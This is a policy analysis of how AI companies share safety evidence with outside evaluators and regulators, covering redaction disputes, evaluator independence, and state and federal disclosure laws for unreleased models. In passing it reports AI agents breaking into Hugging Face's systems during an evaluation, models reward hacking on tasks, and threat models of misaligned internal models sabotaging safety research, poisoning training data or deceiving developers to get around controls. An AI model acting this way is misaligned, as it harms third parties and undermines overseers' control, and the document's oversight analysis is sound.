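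Brinsa compares the wording of the two versions. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

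The public statement was correct on that indicator, since 1.97 is below two. But the gap is only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below the doubling that its safety policy treats as a threshold.

Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the difference. This is good evidence that confidential access can help the public even when the underlying data stay secret, as long as the evaluator can criticise what the company has published.

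Anthropic's policy measures acceleration against the pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR used Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is not necessarily a doubling of the policy's baseline, so METR's assessment does not by itself establish whether Anthropic has now crossed the policy's threshold. Ajeya Cotra, whose colleagues at METR carried out the assessment, said Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of their report and the policy. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

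METR had said less about missing evidence earlier in the year. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR warned that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and a staff survey, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers might assume that an outside evaluator who approved a report also approved its omissions, so evaluators should say whether they examined them.

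### Would the evidence help competitors?

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on the day METR's report came out, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. Publishing them, he said, "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right call, and said the company was still weighing it.

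The commercial reason is the weaker of the two from the public's point of view. Anthropic was preparing that month for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, so it had a lot to gain from keeping valuable methods secret and controlling how investors and politicians saw its research. Protecting profits may be a legitimate aim, but it isn't evidence that the public is better off without the information.

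The safety reason deserves more weight. If a technique doubles the speed of research at one company and four others copy it, the industry could reach dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

How much a rival would learn from a report depends on how detailed it is. If a report says that AI agents now run most of the experiments in a named stage of training, saving three weeks per model, a rival would know which stage to automate first. A report that gives only the three-week saving would show the rival that the saving is possible but not how to achieve it, while still giving the public a useful number.

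Anthropic had already let METR publish the finding that heavy use of AI appears to have roughly doubled a leading company's pace, which may be the most encouraging fact for a competitor. Rivals now have a reason to try the same thing, though the redactions can still slow them down by hiding the methods.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued earlier that sharing information about AI capabilities does less to speed up AI than people fear. His argument supports publishing measurements, such as the scores of unreleased models. It gives less support for publishing the material McCandlish described, because an explanation of how a company speeds up its research reveals methods as well as capabilities.

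Six weeks before METR's report came out, Cotra argued for publishing evidence. She thinks the science of how people might lose control of AI is at an early stage. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, they can't easily tell whether training simply taught it to pass. Most of companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

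For this reason, Cotra thinks it is too early for evaluators to concentrate on checking claims. She would rather they worked like scientists, proposing hypotheses about risk, looking for many kinds of evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods and test whether they work on their own models, which she sees as a step towards shared technical standards.

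Cotra and McCandlish are partly talking about different information. McCandlish's argument is weak for a description of how one company monitors its AI agents, which could help competitors become safer and would probably not make them much faster. The conflict is much harder to avoid in a study of acceleration, because the best evidence that research is speeding up may also show what is speeding it up. Cotra accepts that the need to protect intellectual property rules out perfect transparency.

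McCandlish's argument also gets stronger as AI gets better at research, because the methods become more valuable and more dangerous to share. If companies follow it consistently, the public will see less of the evidence as the risk grows. Publishing the details after a delay would help somewhat. When a company makes two years of progress in one year, its methods probably go out of date quickly, so a redaction might need to last only six months or a year. But readers would still lack the evidence when they could best act on it.

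Another possibility is to show the full report to a few more people. Thezvi suggests that the US Congress ask to see it, and subpoena it if necessary.

### How METR and Redwood negotiated with OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models went out of control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behavior.

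The organisations planned for two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, which supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written about the incident from an incomplete record. An evaluator's report should therefore state what the evaluators asked for, what they received and when, because a general statement such as "OpenAI gave us access to transcripts" would have been true even after the first visit, when the record was still incomplete.

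OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been left out. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

Changes in emphasis and tone can matter even if every fact stays in the report. An evaluator could move the most damaging fact from the summary to an appendix, where few journalists would find it. Readers could judge such changes if evaluators published a list of the substantial edits a company requested, with the reasons.

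METR and Redwood also disclosed that they worried developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. OpenAI did not need to demand anything for this to happen, and a contract guaranteeing editorial control would not prevent it, since the evaluators would be using that control to be careful. They deserve credit for disclosing this, because readers could not have discovered it from the text.

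Even so, the public learned much more about the evidence than it did from the Anthropic assessment. Cotra wrote that anyone who read the Hugging Face report carefully could interpret the incident about as well as she could. The investigators described their methods in an appendix but did not share their code or the prompts they used to analyse the transcripts.

The difference may have more to do with the subject than with the companies. Investigators can explain an incident by describing what the agents did, which reveals little about how OpenAI builds its models. Explaining why research is speeding up reveals more, because it requires describing the research itself.

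### What evaluators ask for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control" by the company. OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, which represents evaluation organisations, published an open letter on what such arrangements would need. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

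The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control over their reports. AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find. Each company should also work with several organisations that have different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

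The transparency condition covers evaluators' methods and findings, the access they had and the terms they agreed to. The signatories want limits on non-disclosure agreements and want evaluators to be able to contact the company's board directly. They would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

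The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues when the findings are unwelcome. It says evaluators should be able to talk to staff one-to-one and should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories work for organisations, including METR, SecureBio, Active Site and Transluce, that would gain access and perhaps money if companies accepted these conditions, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. This potential conflict of interest is a reason to look at the conditions critically, but most of them would be ordinary requirements in other kinds of auditing.

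The letter's conditions might not have kept the redacted evidence in METR's report. Anthropic defended its redactions by citing commercial sensitivity and public safety, and the letter allows redactions for intellectual property and public safety. Anthropic would have had to show that these interests were critical and restore the material later, but the letter does not specify who decides whether an interest is critical. If the company decides, it could remove most of an evaluator's evidence even when the evaluator has full control over its conclusions.

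### What companies have offered

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought much more control over what embedded evaluators could publish than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. A contract that Reuters saw allows a company to stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent, a term that is common in the technology industry.

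Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said the description was not accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions.

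To prevent leaks, the companies also discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Monitoring could make interviews much less useful, because staff may not criticise a safety practice while a colleague is listening. The ban would make it harder to compare companies, which is one of the main things an outside organisation can do that a company's own staff cannot.

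On 14 October, METR proposed terms of its own, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three-level system that Anthropic announced the next day. METR is at the highest level. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams.

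| Terms | Who approves publication | What the company may redact | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's conditions | The evaluator | Critical interests in five areas, for a limited time | Equal to senior risk assessors, except for third parties' data |
| METR's acceleration assessment | METR, for its main conclusions | Any non-public information | Selected data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's lowest level | Anthropic | Anthropic can withhold approval | A narrow investigation |
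| Anthropic's middle level | The evaluator | Some information, but the evaluator can object in public | More information than at the lowest level |
| Anthropic's highest level | The evaluator | Narrowly defined information, with the same right to object | Similar to an employee's, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| OpenAI's stated practice in October | The evaluator | Confidential information, but the evaluator can disclose major redactions | Agreed before testing |

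Anthropic's highest level comes close to what the Forum wants. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. The Forum also wants redactions to expire, which Anthropic has not promised.

These better terms did not apply to the assessment that METR published three weeks later. McCandlish said that work on the assessment began well before Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and was separate from that commitment. The November redactions are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave under the new agreement. Better evidence will come when METR's embedded staff want to publish something that Anthropic considers valuable.

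The right to object in public is useful but limited. If METR said, for example, that Anthropic had hidden a number that made its safety claim less convincing, readers would know there was a dispute but could not tell who was right. None of the terms in the table gives the decision to a neutral person. A company and an evaluator could appoint one in advance, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, to read the disputed passages and rule on them. Companies might resist letting another outsider see their secrets, but this would add only a few people to the evaluators who already have access.

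OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Since METR also works with Anthropic, neither company seems to have banned a whole organisation from working with its rival, though either could still restrict individual staff. Readers can judge such agreements by whether the company can block a report, how long redactions last and whether the evaluator can publicly object to them.

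### Evaluators' dependence on the companies

An evaluator can have good publication rights and still hesitate to use them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who heads Humane Intelligence PBC, signed the Forum's letter. She told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

SecureBio's arrangement with Anthropic shows how this could happen. SecureBio is at the lowest level, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic may have good reason to start cautiously with an organisation that is new to its internal systems. But its decision will depend partly on the review, so SecureBio has to criticise the company that decides how much SecureBio may do next.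 Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for moving evaluators up a level and excluding their findings from those criteria.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Under the Forum's conditions, Faculty's independence would depend on how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work, so the companies can largely set the terms.

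### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Editorial control matters less if companies ignore the reports. In these cases, companies responded most clearly on access and information. OpenAI supplied better transcripts after METR and Redwood pointed out the gaps. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had become more open in negotiations by 8 October, shortly after the evaluators' open letter, but did not say why.

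It is harder to show that an evaluation changed how a company manages a risk. METR objected that Anthropic's February report had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. By August, Anthropic was publishing a statement about how much its research had sped up. METR's criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic had also discussed acceleration in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, so it may have been moving toward such a statement anyway. METR found that the published statement understated the acceleration.

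After METR's November report, McCandlish said that Anthropic would announce new steps to strengthen its safety and security practices. To find out whether an evaluation leads to changes, outsiders need the evaluator's recommendations, the company's reply to each one and a date for checking the result. A company could publish all these without revealing how it trains its models.

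## When must results be disclosed, and do the rules reach unreleased models?

Staff at an AI company may work with a model for months before the public can use it, and some models are never released. Whether outsiders hear about a dangerous ability in that time depends on when the company must report it. The company might have to report when it finds the ability, starts using the model internally or releases the model, or on fixed dates.

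### Four moments for a report

Suppose a company finds on 10 March that its new model can break into well-defended networks. Its staff start using the model for research on 15 March, and the company releases it on 1 July. The company would have to report the result on 10 March if the rule were tied to discovery, on 15 March if it were tied to internal use, and by 31 March if reports were due at the end of each quarter. If the rule were tied to release, the company would not have to report until 1 July, about 16 weeks after the finding, or at all if it kept the model for its own use.

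Reporting a result as soon as it is discovered gives people outside the company the most time to prepare, but first results are often wrong. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was more than twice the figure it reached after excluding successes that came from reward hacking. A rule that requires reporting at discovery would also have to define when a company has found something, or the company could delay by calling its result preliminary. The company could send a regulator a short confidential warning first, then report the full result after checking it.

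Some dangers begin with internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or poison the next model's training data. But it is hard to say when internal use begins, because developers keep training and redeploying the models their staff use.

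Release is much easier to identify, and by then the company has usually finished most of its tests. Fixed reporting dates cover models that the company never releases, and a regulator can easily see when a report is late. However, a result could be almost three months old when the company reports it. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% in three months.

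### What voluntary promises left open in 2025

In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new models they released. Two releases in spring 2025 showed how much discretion that promise gave them.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March but published no model card for about three weeks. It called the first version experimental, although people outside the company were already using it. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model was not one of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. Both companies decided for themselves whether a report was due, Google by judging what counted as a release and OpenAI by judging which models were important enough to need one.

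The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, removes some of this discretion by requiring a developer to publish its report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for almost any purpose other than developing or evaluating it, and the law makes no exception for experimental versions. A three-week delay like Google's would therefore break the law if the law covered the model.

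The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training, so a developer can't avoid a report just by saying that better models exist. But outsiders usually don't know how much computing power a company used, so they may be unable to tell whether it owed a report. The duty also applies to "substantially modified" versions of older models, and each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. A company in OpenAI's position could still argue that an update was too small to report.

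### What the laws require

New York and Illinois have laws closely resembling SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The state's governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

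The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet duties under the AI Act, which are already in force. The table compares the main requirements for large developers, which the three states define as companies that have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
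|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In use | Not yet in effect | Not yet in effect; safety framework and audits start in 2028 |
| Results due at release | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, for the public | A model report, for the EU's AI Office | Same as California | Same as California, in a machine-readable format |
| Results on internal use | A summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, for the Office of Emergency Services | A description in the model report of how the developer uses the model | A similar summary, for an office in the Department of Financial Services | A similar summary, for the state's emergency management agency |
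| Timing of internal-use reports | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | With the model report | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule, with updates the agency agrees to |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | None, but the developer must say how far outside evaluators were involved | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Same as California | Annual independent audit of compliance |
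| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states also want developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

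The state laws require summaries of assessments, but these summaries could be very short. A developer could write that it had tested a model for help with biological weapons, found the risk low and involved one outside evaluator for two weeks. SB 53 does not require developers to report the number of questions, the elicitation methods or the confidence interval. It only encourages them to match or exceed the industry's best practice. A developer could therefore report an uplift study in one sentence, without giving either group's success rate.

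The assessments also cover only catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A company that measured how much AI was speeding up its research would have to report the result only if it was part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

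Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The redactions never expire, although the AI Evaluator Forum asked for time limits in an open letter. Readers would still know that something was missing, and the written reason could help an attorney general challenge a redaction.

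The EU requires disclosure of results directly to regulators, whereas California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their release reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Lawmakers reduced the penalties in both of the older laws. New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company would probably care more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

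Illinois will have the strongest outside check of the three states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

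The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to establish whether a benchmark measured the right thing. If a framework promised only a weak test, a company could run that test, report it accurately and pass the audit. The state agency can ask to see the audit, but only with the redactions the law permits.

California dropped a similar rule from SB 53 before the bill became law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

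### How far the laws reach unreleased models

SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model that only the company uses, because internal use doesn't count as deployment. The quarterly summaries are meant to cover this gap by giving a state agency some information about unreleased models, but the public doesn't see it. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models. Amendments removed this requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature.

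The law also requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use and does not list tests that the assessment must include. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses this risk, and must follow that framework. But a company whose framework commits it to only a yearly review could have very little to report in most of its quarterly summaries.

The state laws also differ in what agencies can do with the summaries. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office pass them to other parts of government. California's law explicitly allows its agency to pass on incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. California's emergency office might therefore be unsure whether it could show a worrying summary to a federal agency with more technical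 staff. All three states will publish yearly reports with anonymised information about incidents, starting with California in 2027, but none has to publish totals from the internal-use summaries.

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines, but a test result does not count as an incident. If a company found that its unreleased model could help a beginner make a weapon, it would not have to tell California within 15 days, because no harm would have occurred. It could include the finding in its next quarterly summary.

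Even a real incident with an unreleased model may fall outside the rules. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, with no known deaths or injuries. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI disclosed the breach, but SB 53 probably would not have required it to.

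The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill written in response to the breach, has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems and would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

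### The federal bill and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, would cover more of companies' internal use of AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the two drew it from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act.

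The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties:

| Developer | Main duties in the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a frontier model | Publish a report on capabilities, uses, restrictions and risk assessments at or before release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, register with the government and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
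| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed independent organisation to assess risks continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

Under the continuous assessment, an independent organisation would have access at any time, so it could see a new test result without waiting for a release or the end of a quarter. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Breaking the reporting rules could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that published a required report 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million, compared with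 a maximum of $1 million in California.

The bill would also count more events as incidents. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the bill's four types of critical safety incident require no harm, and that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would be much more likely to qualify.

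The bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would override only weaker state laws. The full text had not been published by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

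If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass an AI bill from the summer by that date, but it describes a bill that would fund a federal standards centre, so he may have meant a different one. Democrats will control both chambers in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the form of the Democrats' work on AI is still unclear, and that states may move faster.

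Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could see results from unreleased models, but none of these measures requires a company to publish results or sets a deadline for doing so. Courts cannot enforce the Accord, so companies keep much the same discretion that Google and OpenAI had in 2025.

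### What companies could report about internal models

Charnock and colleagues argue that the rules in force mention internal use but don't specify what companies should disclose about it. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments. The EU Code requires a description of how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A company could meet the Code's requirement by writing that staff use a model "for coding and research", or by explaining how much of its training system the model had rewritten.

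They propose a list of questions about capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. It covers any model that does important internal work, such as AI research, creating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can use the same model. A released model with access to a company's training systems could do damage there too. The capability part has four questions:

| Question | What the answer could reveal | How to limit the risk of disclosure |
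|---|---|---|
| How are the internal models related to the public ones? | What safety training they probably had, and which models are shaping the next ones | Tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay |
| How do they score on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research? | A sudden jump in ability | Little protection needed, since companies already publish such scores at release |
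| What share of the computing power for running models inside the company do they use? | How quickly the company is handing research to AI | Publish a rough or normalised figure and keep the details confidential |
| How do their abilities differ from those of public models in important fields? | A large advance in a field such as cyberattack | Describe the difference broadly |

The last question is probably the most useful to the public, because the answer would give people early warning of abilities not yet on the market. Charnock and colleagues list it among the four questions they would ask first. The other three are which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond to them, what safety measures it has, and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

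The benchmark question is weaker. It names RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, but Charnock and colleagues concede that the best models may be close to the top of both. A company could report almost the same score every quarter while its models got much better at longer research projects. It would also need to report the usual details about tools, token budgets and elicitation with its scores.

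The question about computing power needs a clearer definition. If a company does half of its internal work on an unreleased model and half on a released one, and uses both for AI research, the proposal's definition counts both as internally deployed, so the answer would be 100%. But Charnock and colleagues also describe the measure as a comparison with public models, which would give 50%. Companies should report the share for unreleased models separately, or outsiders could easily misread the trend.

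### Every 90 days, or sooner

Charnock and colleagues want a report whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They also want new benchmark scores after each major model update or every 90 days. They prefer a regular standalone report to a section in a system card, because the card might omit internal work that did not contribute to the released model.

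This schedule fixes a weakness in SB 53, which lets companies wait for the next scheduled summary even if they make a major advance the day after sending the last one. But the company itself would decide whether a change was significant. Charnock and colleagues mention another proposal, in which a company updates its report when something undermines its previous safety case (the argument that its use of the model is safe). If little had changed, the company could mostly confirm the old report.

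That trigger is more precise, but how precise depends on how specific the safety case was. Suppose a company had argued that its model was safe to use because it could not complete research tasks longer than eight hours without help. A test showing success on 20-hour tasks would clearly require a new report. If the company had written only that its safeguards were "appropriate to the model's abilities", almost no result would contradict the safety case. Charnock and colleagues also warn that frequent triggers could lead companies to rush their reports or fill them in badly.

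Under the proposal, companies would publish a redacted general report and send the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, the public might learn that an internal model was much better at finding software flaws than any released one, while a regulator would learn its scores, how many staff had access and what safeguards were in place. Until the risks of disclosure are clearer, however, the companies would decide what goes in each version, so the public one could contain little.

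### Objections to early disclosure

Early reports could reveal a company's strategy. If a company disclosed that a new internal model belonged to no existing family, rivals might realise that it had completed a large new training run months before release. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies give this information to auditors and regulators first. They also propose that companies publish rough figures on computing power, and point out that Anthropic has already published a fourfold productivity gain from its internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's figure was hard to interpret, so outsiders may not learn much from a rough number.

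The work could also be a burden, because tests of AI agents need a lot of computing power and carefully chosen methods, and a company with several internal models might have to repeat them four times a year. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers already run these benchmarks for releases and that most of the cost would come from setting up the process. Companies could also reuse material from the confidential summaries that state laws require. This reply is probably right about benchmarks at large companies, but Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the costs. An uplift trial could not fit into a 90-day cycle, so reports on internal models would have to rely mostly on cheaper and weaker evidence.

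A company might also avoid looking for problems that it would have to disclose. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could keep such reviews confidential, which might make companies more willing to allow them. They accept that confidentiality would not protect a company from a regulator who disliked the findings. But a company can't fix a problem it doesn't look for, and they think finding weaknesses early is in its own interest.

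The objection about competition is harder to answer. If a company revealed that it had moved half of its computing power to AI research, its rivals might do the same. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving such figures only to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. That would reduce the danger, but the public would not see one of the clearest signs that AI is taking over AI research.

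Another argument for transparency about internal models is that it could weaken the incentive to race. A company that doesn't know how good its rivals' unreleased models are may overestimate them and cut its own testing short to catch up. Suppose two companies each have an internal model that can complete 20-hour tasks, but each believes the other's can complete 60-hour tasks. Both would have less reason to hurry if they saw the real figures. Secret models would also become less valuable if everyone learned about them within 90 days, because a company could no longer surprise its rivals with a large lead.

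This works only if the truth is reassuring. If one company had reached 60 hours, publishing the result would confirm the other's fear, the reaction Shevlane and colleagues warned about. Companies would also have to believe each other's reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily verify a report without access to the models, although a written record would make a false claim riskier for the company.

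Outside evaluators could help with both problems. Charnock and colleagues note that METR assessed the risks from internal models at OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic in early 2026, and that all four gave it access to their strongest internal models. An evaluator with such access could say publicly whether the leading companies were roughly level, without disclosing any company's score. If one company were far ahead, the evaluator could tell governments first, though its public silence might then reveal that lead.
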